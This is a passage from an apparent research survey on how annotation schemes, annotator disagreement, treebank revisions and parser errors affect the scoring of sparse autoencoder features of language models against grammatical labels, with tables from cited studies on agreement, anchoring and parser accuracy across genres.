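Studies of sparse features use both of the comparison methods that gave opposite answers for BERT. Scoring a single feature by F1 resembles the attention method, because the autoencoder learns its features without labels and the annotation scheme is used only for scoring. Ranking features by their weights in a probe, as Bondielli and colleagues did, resembles the structural probe, because the scheme's labels help determine the ranking. The two procedures could favour different schemes even for the same autoencoder, so a test would need to report results from both.

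Comparing existing studies can't replace such a test. Bondielli and colleagues used UD labels, and Chanin and colleagues used Penn Treebank tags, but they also studied different features and different text. Their results could differ for any of these reasons.

Researchers could test how the annotation scheme affects interpretations of word-class features without labelling new text, because English UD treebanks usually give each word a Penn-style tag as well as its UD class. Replacing UD with SUD would not help with this test, because SUD keeps UD's word classes. The switch would matter for features that describe relations, because SUD uses one label for some relations that UD separates, such as the complements of "consider".

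A broad category can match a broad feature regardless of the theory behind the category. Researchers could control for this by merging UD relations at random into categories of about the same size as SUD's and rescoring the features. The results would support SUD's grouping only if it scored better than most of the random ones. For relations, researchers would also need a baseline that uses only word order, since many English complements come right after a verb and a feature might respond mainly to that position.

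The choice of layer can also bias a comparison. Kuznetsov and Gurevych found role information in different layers when they probed with different schemes, but a sparse autoencoder normally covers only one layer. Comparing UD with another scheme at the layer where UD probes work best would give UD an advantage before any features are scored.

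## Disagreement and revision among human annotators

Annotators have to decide how a scheme's definitions apply to each word, and the teams that maintain treebanks keep revising those decisions for years. A feature's score therefore depends partly on who labelled the text, how they worked, and which release of the treebank a researcher used. Disagreements between annotators also tend to recur on the same words and constructions, so they can change which feature scores highest, as a tagger's systematic errors can.

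### Debatable labels and mistakes

Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014), in *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?*, asked annotators with linguistics degrees to label the words in English newspaper text, tweets and transcribed speech using 12 broad word classes. Each kind of text had 500 sentences or tweets, each labelled by two annotators, who had no guidelines for hard cases.

The annotators disagreed about much the same things in all three kinds of text, such as whether "out" in "get out" is a preposition or a particle, "stone" in "stone lion" an adjective or a noun, "my" in "my house" a pronoun or a determiner, and "later" in "see you later" an adjective or an adverb. The researchers ranked pairs of word classes by how often annotators confused them. The rankings for different kinds of text correlated at 0.64 to 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order. Untrained people recruited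 online produced a similar ranking, though it correlated with the experts' ranking for newspaper text at only 0.49.

Three linguists with doctorates examined 440 pairs of conflicting tags from newspaper text and judged whether each tag was plausible in its context. They found errors in only about 20% of the conflicts. Plank and colleagues estimate that less than 2% of all the labels had no linguistic justification, even though the annotators worked without guidelines. When they showed ten of the hard cases to nine linguistics faculty members, the faculty disagreed on eight of them.

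"Plausible" is an easier standard to meet than "correct under the guidelines". If a scheme makes "my" a pronoun everywhere, an annotator who tags it as a determiner has made a mistake, even though a linguist could defend the choice. This may explain why an earlier analysis of the same newspaper corpus blamed many of its inconsistencies on mistakes, as Wisniewski and Yvon (2019) note in *How Bad are PoS Taggers in Cross-Corpora Settings?*

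The easier standard is often the more relevant one for interpreting features, because there is no particular reason to expect a language model to follow a treebank's guidelines. For example, a feature that fires on "the", "this" and "my" matches a defensible analysis in which possessives are determiners, but if it is scored against a treebank that tags "my" as a pronoun, every "my" counts as a false positive.

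Plank and colleagues argue that projects should keep such disagreements instead of using guidelines to suppress them, because strict guidelines bias models towards one theory. A researcher could then score a feature against each annotator's labels separately. However, careless labels would remain alongside thoughtful ones, and software separates the two poorly. Plank and colleagues' best classifier, which used only word forms, detected errors with an F1 of about 0.7 on a balanced set.

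### How often annotators agree

Many projects report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of words on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share expected if each assigned labels at random but with their usual frequencies. If they agree on 95% of words and would agree on 15% by chance, κ is 0.94.

Recent studies often report high agreement on word classes. *AfriSUD* (2026), a collection of treebanks for African languages, reports agreement from 0.88 for Kinyarwanda to 0.96 for Runyankore. Experience improves agreement, at least for dependency trees. *A UD Treebank for Bohairic Coptic* (2025) reports much higher agreement on heads and relations among experienced researchers than among novice students on an earlier Coptic treebank, who scored in the 80s. But experienced annotators may agree partly because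 they have learned the same arbitrary conventions.

Agreement looks much worse when measured on whole sentences. In *MasakhaPOS* (Dione, Adelani and colleagues, 2023), three native speakers labeled news text in each of 20 African languages with UD's word classes. In 13 of the languages the annotators worked separately, and in four of those they agreed on fewer than half of the sentences. The sentences in those four languages average about 25 words. If the annotators had a 97% chance of agreeing on each word, independently of the other words, they would agree on a whole 25-word sentence only 47% of the time (0.97²⁵).

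Some of the disagreements involved distinctions that fit the languages poorly. The Yorùbá word "pé" comes from a verb meaning "say" and introduces the second clause in the Yorùbá for "Olú forgot that Bolá has gone". It can be analysed as a verb in a series or as a subordinating conjunction. In Wolof, words for qualities such as "quick" behave much like verbs. The teams resolved every disagreement and published one label per word, so someone using the data to look for a shared adjective feature will not see which labels were disputed.

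### Labels made by correcting a parser

Many labels attributed to human annotators began as software output. Dione and colleagues labelled 100 sentences per language by hand, trained a language model on them, and had annotators correct its predictions for the other 1,400. This saves a lot of work, but it risks anchoring, in which people's judgments move towards an answer they have already seen.

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured anchoring on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. Their five annotators were students with months of training and practice. For each sentence, one student annotated from scratch, a second reviewed that annotation, a third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. The fifth later judged the results. The reviewers did not know where the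 labels came from, and they had to mark their approval of each word so they could not overlook it.

This produced three gold standards for the same text. The table gives each parser's LAS against them.

| How people made the gold standard | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated from scratch, then reviewed | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Corrected the Turbo parser's output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Corrected the RBG parser's output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

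The Turbo parser gained almost 7 points when the gold standard came from its own output, which removed 39% of its apparent errors. Each parser also gained 2 to 3 points when the standard came from the other parser's output, apparently because the two parsers tend to produce some of the same analyses, which the reviewers accepted.

Ordinary disagreement between people can't explain these gains. If the reviewers had formed their opinions independently, a parser would have scored about the same on average against all three standards. Reviewers for the first standard may also have been anchored, since they saw another student's work and changed the head or relation of only about 5% of words. But neither they nor the students whose work they reviewed had seen a parser's output for the sentence.

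The parser-based labels were also worse on average. The judges, who did not know the labels' sources, preferred the human-made label to the Turbo-based one in 64% of disagreements about word class, 64% about heads and 62% about relations. They preferred it to the RBG-based one in 57%, 61% and 58% of disagreements, respectively, though the word-class preference was not statistically significant.

Most of the harm came from choices that only one parser had made. When a reviewer approved such a choice and it differed from the human-made standard, the judges preferred the human-made label 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had made the same choice, that preference fell to 52% for word classes and relations and 58% for heads. Many of those shared choices may be defensible alternatives of the kind Plank and colleagues describe.

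Even a defensible annotation choice can affect a feature's score if a parser makes it consistently and human correctors leave it in place. A feature that groups words as the parser does will match the corrected treebank better than it would match a treebank that people had annotated from scratch. Anchoring also weakens hand checks of a tagger's labels, because a checker who can see the tagger's answer may be influenced by it. It is safer for checkers to label the sampled words without seeing that answer or the feature's activations.

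In a separate experiment on 300 newspaper sentences, Berzak and colleagues measured agreement without showing anyone a parser's output. Two students annotated each sentence from scratch, and a different reviewer corrected each version. The final versions agreed on the word class for 95.65% of words, the head for 94.17%, and both the head and the relation for 90.33%.

Measured agreement is higher when annotators start from the same software output. An early Penn Treebank study, which Berzak and colleagues cite, found 92.8% agreement on word classes when annotators worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a tagger's output. Taggers had also scored above 97% on Penn Treebank text for more than a decade, so they matched its labels more often than two trained students matched each other. The taggers had probably learned labeling patterns specific to that treebank. A probe or a group of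 features could also capture these patterns, so small gains when accuracy is already high are weak evidence of better grammatical knowledge.

### When a parser and the gold label disagree

A parser trained on a treebank can help find mistakes in it. *The UD-NewsCrawl Treebank* (2025), which presents a large collection of Tagalog news, trained a parser on its own annotations and prioritized reviewing the places where the parser and the annotations differed. This is efficient, but it misses the mistakes that the parser has learned to repeat.

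*UD-English-CHILDES* (2025) combines three earlier treebanks of English conversations with children, two of which had automatic word-class tags. Many of the errors that its annotators corrected came from clashes between those tags and the relation labels. According to *CAIT* (2026), about 3.5% of the possessive pronouns in the combined treebank, such as "his" in "his coffee", still have the relation for determiners instead of the one for possessives. A parser trained on the treebank also tends to use the determiner relation for these pronouns. A rate of 3.5% seems too low to cause a general tendency, so the odd labels may be concentrated in particular contexts. *CAIT* identified the problem by comparing this parser with one trained on standard UD treebanks.

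In *THIVLVC*, Pommeret, Wagret and Deret (2026) tested more directly whether the gold label should be presumed correct when a system disagrees with it. They used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, to revise a conventional parser's analyses of Latin. Two annotators compared the system's analysis with the gold standard in 300 cases where the two differed, without knowing which was which. Both annotators preferred the same analysis in 167 cases, choosing the system's in 89 and the gold standard's in 78.

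This shows that the gold label was a poor guide to which analysis specialists would prefer in the disputed cases. It does not show that the system was better, because the split is close to even and the annotators' κ was only 0.49. When a sparse feature and a gold label disagree, researchers could use the same blind comparison instead of assuming that the feature is wrong.

The disputed cases had several causes. The gold standard labelled the complement of "pertinere" ("to pertain") in two ways, although the verb and preposition were the same. It also labelled the preposition "ex" as a clause marker in one sentence, which was probably a slip. For "unde" ("whence"), the treebank that supplied the system's examples used a more specific relation than the test treebank, and either choice was defensible. In one line of Seneca, "hic" could mean "this" or "here", and the guidelines do not resolve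 the ambiguity.

Debatable distinctions can account for a substantial part of a parser's measured errors. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a project that built a treebank of medieval Latin by correcting a parser's output. About a third of the final parser's errors fell on distinctions where a second annotator would be most likely to disagree.

### Two English treebanks under one scheme

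The two largest English treebanks in UD are the English Web Treebank (EWT) and GUM, which Bondielli and colleagues used for their word-class features. In *Are UD Treebanks Getting More Consistent?*, Zeldes and Schneider (2023) trained parsers on successive releases of each treebank and tested them on both. They used only the GUM documents already in the 2020 release, so the texts stayed the same while the labels changed. The table gives the LAS for the first and last releases they tested.

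| Trained on | Tested on | Version 2.6 (2020) | Version 2.11 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWT | EWT | 90.24 | 90.90 |
| GUM | EWT | 81.78 | 84.27 |
| GUM | GUM | 87.90 | 89.48 |
| EWT | GUM | 83.89 | 84.74 |

Training on GUM instead of EWT lowered scores on EWT's test sentences by 8.5 points with the 2020 labels and 6.6 points with the 2022 labels. The texts were the same both times, so the revised annotation, not genre, must have caused the improvement. But the remaining 6.6-point drop has several causes. EWT contains blogs, emails, reviews and other web text, while GUM also covers academic writing, fiction and interviews. The GUM subset is also less than half the size of EWT, so parsers trained on it had less data.

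In the other direction, the gap between the parsers widened. On GUM's test sentences, those trained on EWT had scored 4.0 points lower than those trained on GUM, and the difference grew to 4.7 points because the GUM-trained parsers improved more. Revisions can improve a treebank's internal consistency more than its consistency with another treebank.

The parsers' errors give some idea of the causes. The parsers most often confused phrases that modify a noun with phrases that modify a verb, as in "eat a pizza with anchovies" and "eat a pizza with a fork". Zeldes and Schneider think this confusion is unlikely to come from different annotation practices, but other errors clearly did. For example, the head of "Hong Kong" was the second word in EWT but the first in GUM, and the two treebanks used different relations for the number in "Page 3".

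Comparing identical strings of words removes most of the effect of genre. Wisniewski and Yvon searched UD's 2018 release for strings that occurred more than once with different word classes. They found 580 strings that appeared in both EWT and PUD, a smaller English treebank, but never with the same labelling in both. They checked these by hand and judged 407 (70%) to be inconsistencies and the rest to be real ambiguities. For example, "n't" was always tagged as a particle in EWT's training text but sometimes as an adverb in PUD. There were also inconsistencies within EWT, where "Notice" was tagged as a noun in one copy of an email disclaimer and as a proper noun in another.

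EWT and GUM looked much more alike by this measure. About 9% of the strings they shared had inconsistent word classes, compared with 8.7% within EWT and 8.2% within GUM. These figures include real ambiguities. The two treebanks' annotations may therefore differ more in heads and relations than in word classes. A researcher could apply the same control to a sparse feature by scoring it only on strings that occur in both treebanks. The feature's activations should be similar on both copies of a string, so a large difference in score would probably come from the labels.

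Chen (2026), in *How Much Does Corpus Choice Change Dependency-Distance Estimates?*, compared two UD treebanks in each of 38 languages. Replacing one treebank with another reversed nearly 40% of the pairwise rankings of languages by the average distance between a word and its head. The two treebanks for a language differed in this distance by 0.19 words on average. Kulmizev and colleagues reported a difference of only 0.14 between the 13-language averages for UD and SUD, but larger differences in single languages may partly cancel out in those averages.

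Chen could not separate annotation from genre, because only the Arabic, Armenian and Italian pairs matched on language variety, period, speakers, translation and genre. The broader finding, that linked words are closer together than they would be in random order, held in every treebank. Broad claims about features may also hold up better than detailed ones. A strong association between a feature and nouns should be less sensitive to a change of treebank than a ranking of the 17 word classes by how compactly a model represents them.

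### The same feature under two releases

A treebank's labels can also change while its text stays the same, as EWT's have. UD publishes a new release about every six months. According to the release notes (Universal Dependencies, 2025), maintainers moved some subordinating conjunctions out of the adposition class in 2015. The score of a "before" feature depends on the boundary between these two classes. In November 2025, maintainers corrected the case of hundreds of uses of "it" and "you" from nominative to accusative. A probe for grammatical case trained on an earlier release would have learned from the wrong labels.

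Two revisions that Zeldes and Schneider describe affect whole groups of words. Until 2021, both treebanks tagged adjectives and verbs inside names as proper nouns, so "Glowing" in "the Glowing Sea" was a proper noun before it became a verb. Many words that introduce clauses, such as "when" and "where", became subordinating conjunctions in EWT in 2020, but by the end of 2022 the maintainers of both treebanks had retagged such words as adverbs.

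The following invented counts illustrate the effect on a feature's score. Suppose a text has 1,000 words inside names, 100 of which are adjectives or verbs, and 1,000 words that introduce subordinate clauses, 200 of which are words such as "when".

| Feature fires on | Class | F1 with old labels | F1 with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 words in names | Proper noun | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Only the 900 nouns in names | Proper noun | 0.95 | 1.00 |
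| All 1,000 clause introducers | Subordinating conjunction | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Only the 800 others | Subordinating conjunction | 0.89 | 1.00 |

After the revision, a search for the best feature for each class would select a different feature than before, although the model, the autoencoder and the text had not changed. A researcher using the old labels might report that the model has a feature for names, but with the new labels might report a feature for nouns used as names and regard the first feature as slightly noisy.

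Researchers can measure this effect without rerunning the model by keeping the recorded coefficients, replacing the labels with those from another release, and recalculating the scores. EWT suits this test because its text doesn't change. GUM gains new documents every year, so a comparison has to use only the documents that both releases contain. An announcement on LINGUIST List (2025) reported that GUM had grown to 268,208 tokens after merging with a separate test set. The comparison also has to allow for changes in how annotators divide text into tokens. In GUM, "data-driven" was once one token and is now three.

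### Traces of an earlier format

Some differences between EWT and GUM come from the formats in which people first annotated them. EWT began as constituent trees, which group words into nested phrases. Software converted these into Stanford Dependencies, a forerunner of UD, and people corrected the result. GUM's annotators worked in Stanford Dependencies from the start, and the project converted the treebank to UD in 2018.

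In *All Roads Lead to UD*, Peng and Zeldes (2018) tested both routes on about 8,300 tokens of GUM for which they had made correct UD trees. Conversion from Stanford Dependencies gave 1.7% of words the wrong head. Adding information about names, coreference and other properties reduced this to 0.45%. Conversion from constituent trees gave 10.6% of words the wrong head, even after people had corrected those trees. These trees lacked some details that a full constituent treebank can include, so the conversion of EWT may have gone better.

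The constituent route also produced no labels for some rare phenomena, including false starts. A feature that fired on false starts would have matched no category until someone added the label by hand.

A less visible trace of the original annotation may be how rarely links cross in EWT. In "She met a man yesterday who spoke Welsh", the link from "man" to its relative clause crosses the link from "met" to "yesterday". After manual correction, 0.46% of EWT's links were non-projective in this way, compared with 0.79% in GUM. Peng and Zeldes suggest that the difference may come from EWT's original format, which favours unbroken phrases. Genre could also explain it, but when they converted both treebanks automatically from constituent trees, EWT had slightly more such links than GUM (0.34% versus 0.29%), which gives no sign that its genres contain fewer of them.

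Zeldes and Schneider suspect that EWT's unusual analyses of some names were left over from conversion. Its maintainers have since revised several of them. In the 2025 releases, for example, they changed the relations in "Mount Fuji" and for company suffixes such as "Inc."

Word classes have a similar history. EWT's UD classes came mainly from automatic conversion, with corrections over the years. For GUM, Peng and Zeldes derived the UD classes by rule from Penn tags and dependency relations, making "that" a determiner if it modified a noun and a pronoun if it stood alone. A mistaken Penn tag would therefore often produce a mistaken UD class, so the two sets of tags are poor checks on each other's accuracy. But this dependence helps a researcher compare the schemes, because shared mistakes are less likely to explain a difference between a feature's Penn and UD scores.

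## Parser errors on unfamiliar kinds of text

Bondielli and colleagues took their labels from GUM, and Chanin and colleagues took theirs from the Penn Treebank. People had annotated or corrected both sets of labels. Researchers who study rarer features need more text than treebanks contain, so they usually get their labels from a parser. Language models and their autoencoders are trained on web-scale collections that mix prose with source code, lists and many languages, while parsers are trained on much smaller and tidier collections. According to ELIT's *English Datasets*, the English Web Treebank (EWT) has about 233,000 tokens. OntoNotes, a larger corpus used to train many English parsers, has about 1.04 million tokens of newswire but only 240,000 of broadcast conversation.

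A parser assigns a head and a relation to every word, even in text unlike anything in its training data. Its ordinary output doesn't flag the doubtful cases. If a sparse feature fires mostly in one kind of text, its score depends on how well the parser handles the words it fires on, not on the parser's average accuracy.

### Conversation and headlines

*CAIT* tested the standard English model of Stanza, a widely used parser, on 57,400 words of conversation between children and adults. The model, trained on several English UD treebanks, had an LAS of 85.2, compared with 92.5 for a parser trained on other conversations from the same treebank as the test data. Stanza got the whole tree right for 64% of the sentences and the specialised parser for 78%. On children's utterances of three words or fewer, Stanza's LAS was lower still, at 81.0, compared with 90.1 for the specialised parser.

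Many of Stanza's errors involve relations that are rare in edited writing. In "Alright Thomas let's put your shoes and socks on", "Thomas" is a vocative, a word that addresses someone. Stanza often labels such names as the object or the root. In "purple blue green", it usually makes the last word the root and the others its modifiers, although UD treats the three as a list. It also mislabels restarted phrases ("I'm sure I'm sure") and loosely attached questions ("haven't you?"). With Stanza's labels, a feature that fired only on vocatives could look like a poor detector of objects.

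Stanza also missed more relative clauses than the specialised parser. In a separate set of 583 that people had identified, Stanza found 490 (84%) and the specialised parser 537 (92%).

Some of the 7-point difference in LAS may reflect annotation conventions. The training and test conversations came from different collections, but the same project harmonised their labels, so the specialised parser could learn that project's conventions. The gold labels also contain errors, so a parser can be marked wrong for a correct answer. For example, about 5% of nouns that modify other nouns, such as "tomato" in "tomato soup", are labelled with a relation that UD reserves for prepositional phrases.

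Speech differs from writing in its grammar. *Counting trees* compared spoken and written treebanks in English and Slovenian and found that most of the tree structures in speech never occurred in the writing. It counted distinct structures, many of them rare, so this doesn't mean that most spoken sentences are unfamiliar to a parser.

Headlines are edited text, but they often omit articles and auxiliaries. *Weakly Supervised Headline Dependency Parsing* (Benton, Shi and colleagues, 2023) found that Stanza made at least one tagging or parsing error in 56% of 50 sampled headlines. This is a strict measure, since two trained annotators fully agreed on only 72% of the same headlines. But the annotators started from Stanza's output, so the anchoring that Berzak and colleagues measured may have hidden some of Stanza's errors.

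Benton and colleagues then trained a BERT-based parser on EWT and tested it on two sets of headlines. Its LAS was 85.5 on New York Times headlines and 80.6 on a Google collection of headlines from many outlets. It found the correct root in only 74.6% of the Google headlines. It had particular trouble with phrases such as "Will Wright to leave Electronic Arts", where "to leave" stands for "is to leave".

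Further training on 40,000 headlines with automatically derived trees raised root recall on the Google set to 98.2% and LAS to 90.1. These headlines came from the same Google collection, and LAS on the New York Times headlines rose only to 87.1, so even two sets of English headlines can need different training.

### Lists, proofs and other genres

Aoyama, Behzad and colleagues (2023) built GENTLE, a test set of about 17,800 tokens from eight kinds of English text that were missing from the English UD treebanks. They trained Stanza on GUM, which already covers 12 genres. Stanza's LAS was 87.2 on GUM's test texts and 72.4 on the new ones.

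They also had a second person annotate the opening of documents in each genre, about 200 to 250 tokens per genre, so Stanza's errors can be compared with human disagreement. The table gives the LAS in each case.

| Kind of text | Stanza, full raw text | Stanza, opening passages | Second annotator, same passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course syllabuses | 59.9 | 81.1 | 89.5 |
| Mathematical proofs | 65.6 | 50.7 | 83.6 |
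| Dictionary entries | 70.8 | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| Poetry | 71.7 | 87.6 | 88.4 |
| Legal documents | 74.0 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| Medical notes | 77.6 | 83.4 | 87.0 |
| Esports commentary | 78.8 | 79.4 | 81.6 |
| Threat letters | 82.8 | 85.6 | 90.5 |

On the opening passages of poetry and legal documents, Stanza's labels were almost as close to the gold labels as the second annotator's were, but on proofs they were 33 points further away than the annotator's. The passages are short, so small differences between genres mean little. Dictionary entries were hard for people to label too, which suggests that the guidelines don't settle how to annotate many of the constructions in them.

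For the passages, Stanza received the gold word boundaries. On raw text it had to find them itself, as it would in most studies of web text. Errors in word boundaries lead to wrong labels and make it harder to match labels to the model's activations. Syllabuses, which contain many bulleted and numbered fragments such as "Week 3 - JavaScript Fundamentals", were affected most.

Stanza's accuracy on Penn-style part-of-speech tags also fell, from 97.5% on GUM to 88.3% across the new genres in GENTLE, with 78.8% on proofs and 75.2% on syllabuses. New vocabulary alone can't explain the drop, because nearly a quarter of the words in proofs, syllabuses and medical notes do not occur in GUM, yet accuracy on medical notes was still 92.9%. Proofs also contain many symbols and single-letter variables, and syllabuses contain many abbreviations such as "TBD".

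Tweets and source code are common in web-scale text but absent from GENTLE. Aoyama and colleagues cite a Finnish study that tested texts including tweets, online discussions and clinical notes and found severe losses in accuracy, especially in LAS. No comparable test appears to exist for source code, and it is unclear what a correct annotation would be. UD defines no dependency tree for a line of Python such as "if x in items", but a tagger would still label "if" and "in", probably as a conjunction and a preposition. A sparse feature for Python keywords could then appear to be a feature for English function words.

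### Why spaCy scores so much lower than Stanza

A September 2026 comparison seems to show that parser choice matters far more than genre. In *DPH Parser*, Ghaly (2026) ran Stanza and the smallest English model of spaCy, another popular toolkit, on the English UD treebanks to evaluate a new rule-based parser. Stanza's UAS was 89.1% on the development sets and 88.7% on the test sets, while spaCy's was 56.9% and 58.6%. The table gives results for some of the test sets.

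| Test set | Stanza UAS (%) | spaCy UAS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GUM | 91.1 | 54.0 |
| EWT | 90.8 | 56.7 |
| Child–adult conversation | 89.2 | 67.6 |
| GENTLE | 84.5 | 52.1 |
| ATIS (flight enquiries) | 76.9 | 39.9 |

Ghaly notes that the spaCy model was the smallest available and was not trained on UD. A more important reason is probably that spaCy's English parser defines heads differently from UD. Explosion, which makes spaCy, lists OntoNotes and the ClearNLP project's conversion of OntoNotes constituent trees among the model's sources. Older spaCy documentation calls the resulting scheme "CLEAR Style".

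UD and spaCy's scheme treat prepositional phrases differently. In "The dog has chased the cat from the room", UD makes "room" the head of "from". Like SUD, spaCy's scheme reverses this link. It makes "from" depend on "chased" with the relation "prep", and "room" depend on "from" with the relation "pobj". These labels come from an older tradition described in *stanford dependencies*, a guideline from GUCorpling, the group that maintains GUM.

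A flawless parse in spaCy's scheme would therefore have two wrong heads out of nine by UD's standard, for a UAS of 78%. If one word in ten were a preposition of this kind, these phrases alone would lower a perfect spaCy parser's score by about 20 points. Forms of "to be" would lower it further. In "The solutions are similar", UD makes "similar" the root, while spaCy's scheme and the Prague scheme that Mikulová and colleagues describe make "are" the root. Only "The" has the same head under UD and spaCy's scheme, so a flawless spaCy parse would score 25%.

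Results from *CAIT* support this explanation. *CAIT* tested spaCy's larger transformer model on the same child–adult test set and obtained a UAS of 68.1%, barely above the small model's 67.6%. If ordinary parsing mistakes caused most of the gap to Stanza, a stronger model should have closed much more of it. Stanza's scores on this set are identical in the two studies, so the evaluations are probably comparable. *CAIT* renamed spaCy's relations to match UD and repaired rare structural faults, but it does not describe reversing the links in prepositional phrases. Its spaCy scores therefore probably still reflect both parsing errors and differences of definition.

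The difference in schemes can change which genre looks hardest. Stanza did slightly better on GUM than on child–adult conversation, while spaCy scored almost 14 points higher on the conversation than on GUM. Short utterances probably contain fewer prepositional phrases, and so fewer places where the two schemes disagree. Someone who overlooked this might conclude from the UD scores that spaCy is unusually good at parsing children's speech.

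Stanza's average may also be slightly too high. According to *CAIT*, Stanza's standard English model was trained on a combination of treebanks that includes PUD and Pronouns. Ghaly lists both only as test sets, so Stanza's training data probably included some of the test sentences.

The mismatch in schemes would also affect feature descriptions. A feature that fired on every noun after a preposition could match spaCy's "pobj" perfectly. UD uses different relations for "room" in "chased from the room" and "Spain" in "the cat from Spain", so the same feature would match each relation only partly. Neither result would be a parsing error, but researchers can easily overlook the difference between the schemes. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) used spaCy's small model to count grammatical labels in headlines and called the model's relations "universal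 dependency tags".

Word classes from spaCy do not have this problem, because spaCy maps its detailed tags to UD's word classes. The spaCy labels that Bhalla and colleagues used for their temporal autoencoders are therefore comparable with UD's, apart from tagging errors.

### Language models as parsers

Recent parsers built on language models are more accurate on familiar text. Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025), in *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing*, fine-tuned several models to write out a sentence's word classes, then its heads, then its relations. On EWT, their best model, based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, reached 98.6% on word classes and an LAS of 94.1, compared with 97.5% and 91.5 for the conventional parser UDPipe 2. Matsuda and colleagues found no sign that their models had seen EWT's heads and relations before, but they suspect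 that the word classes may have been in the pretraining data.

The gains did not carry over evenly to unfamiliar text. Matsuda and colleagues trained one model on 17 languages and tested it on ten treebanks left out of training. LAS was 86.3 for Greek and 82.1 for Swedish, but 55.2 for Hindi and 53.5 for Turkish. The highest score, 87.2, was on a Chinese treebank, but the training data included the same treebank in simplified characters, so this text was hardly new.

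General-purpose models with no special training as parsers were much better at identifying word classes than at building dependency trees. *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on 1,963 Arabic sentences, using gold word segmentation. The table shows results for the two strongest models, both since replaced by their developers.

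| Model | Examples in the prompt | Word classes (%) | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5.2 | None | 91.5 | 74.4 | 53.2 |
| GPT5.2 | 10 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 65.0 |
| Gemini3 | None | 92.6 | 75.3 | 54.7 |
| Gemini3 | 10 | 94.8 | 79.6 | 64.2 |

The ten examples were training sentences similar to the one being parsed. They raised LAS about twice as much as UAS, which suggests that the models did not fully know the treebank's labelling conventions. Even with the examples, about 15% of words had the right head but the wrong relation. A researcher who asked such a model to label subjects and objects would get many labels that follow another convention or no consistent one.

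Historical text can be even harder to parse. *A Reproducible Universal Dependencies-Style Pipeline for Katharevousa Greek Parliamentary Text* (2026) tested parsers on 340 sentences in Katharevousa, an archaising form of Greek once used for official purposes. The standard Greek models of spaCy and Stanza scored 41.8 and 34.0 LAS. Training on Katharevousa raised Stanza's score to 49.4, and the best new parser reached only 51.6.

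### One feature in two sets of headlines

The headline study can be used to calculate how much such errors could change a feature's score. Suppose a sparse feature in BERT fires on every passive subject in both sets of headlines, and on nothing else. Because BERT reads in both directions, the feature can fire on "Man" in "Man arrested in Ohio". Suppose also that a researcher scores the feature against labels from the parser trained on EWT.

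For passive subjects, that parser's F1 was 0.60 on the New York Times headlines but only 0.11 on the Google set. A perfect feature's F1 against the parser's labels equals the parser's own F1, and its apparent precision equals the parser's recall, R. Benton and colleagues do not report recall for this relation, but it follows from F1 and the parser's precision, P:

$$R=\frac{F_1\,P}{2P-F_1}$$

If the parser's precision and recall are equal, both equal its F1. If every word the parser labels as a passive subject really is one, precision is 1 and recall is below F1. The table shows both cases, along with the feature's F1 under labels from the parser further trained on headlines.

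| Score of the same perfect feature | Google headlines | New York Times headlines |
|---|---|---|
| F1, parser trained on EWT | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Precision, if the parser's P and R are equal | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Precision, if the parser adds no false labels | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| F1, parser with headline training | 0.91 | 0.87 |

With the first parser, the feature's apparent precision differs between the two sets by 37 to 49 points in these cases. A researcher might conclude that the model detects passives in one newspaper but not elsewhere. With the second parser, the order reverses and the feature scores slightly higher on the Google headlines, although neither the model nor the text has changed.

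These numbers are approximate because each set may contain as few as 20 passive subjects. But a gap this large is unlikely to come from chance alone.

### Where parser labels remain reliable

The risk is much smaller for common word classes in edited English. Stanza trained on GUM assigned the right Penn-style tag to 97.9% of words in GUM's news texts. Even on the opening passages of GENTLE's legal documents, medical notes and threat letters, it matched the gold tags more often than the second annotator did. It did worse than the annotator overall, mostly because of proofs and dictionary entries. A tagging error rate of 2% or 3% is unlikely to change the description of a feature that fires on nouns in news articles.

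The main relations in a clause also seem fairly robust, though the evidence is less direct. Stanza's LAS on GUM's news was 87.5. That is not far below the agreement between reviewed human annotations of newspaper text, which Berzak and colleagues measured at 90.3% for heads and relations. Parsers made far fewer errors on the New York Times headlines, many of which are complete sentences, than on the Google ones.

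*CAIT* also used parses to sort utterances into broad types, such as questions, imperatives and clauses with an object. On a random sample of 1,000 utterances, the sorting was 89.8% accurate with Stanza's parses and 92.3% accurate with the specialised parser's. This gap of 2.5 points is about a third of the gap in LAS, which suggests that many of Stanza's errors did not change the type of clause.

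The danger is greater for features that seem to represent vocatives, passive subjects or list items, especially if they fire mainly on unusual text. A blind hand check of such a feature's firings in each genre need not take long. In the headline study, two annotators and two adjudicators each spent about a minute per headline, so checking 100 headlines would take the four of them less than seven hours in total.

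## Experiments in which the true labels are known or altered

A sparse feature can fit a grammatical label badly because the label is wrong, because the scheme divides words differently from the model, or because the autoencoder failed to isolate something the model represents well. Treebank studies can't easily separate these causes, which may all be present at once. Controlled experiments hold some of them fixed. Researchers have added known errors to labels, trained models on artificial languages with exact word classes, and written pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical property.

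### Labels with random errors

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse features help when labels contain errors. They might, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful features has less freedom to fit mistakes. The test covered 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, most of them unrelated to grammar, and used the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. One probe used the raw activations, and another used the 128 sparse features whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

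They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random member of the class than to a random non-member, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC}=P(s^+>s^-)+\tfrac12\,P(s^+=s^-)$$

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the two scores. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. Unlike F1, AUC doesn't depend on a threshold or on how common the class is.

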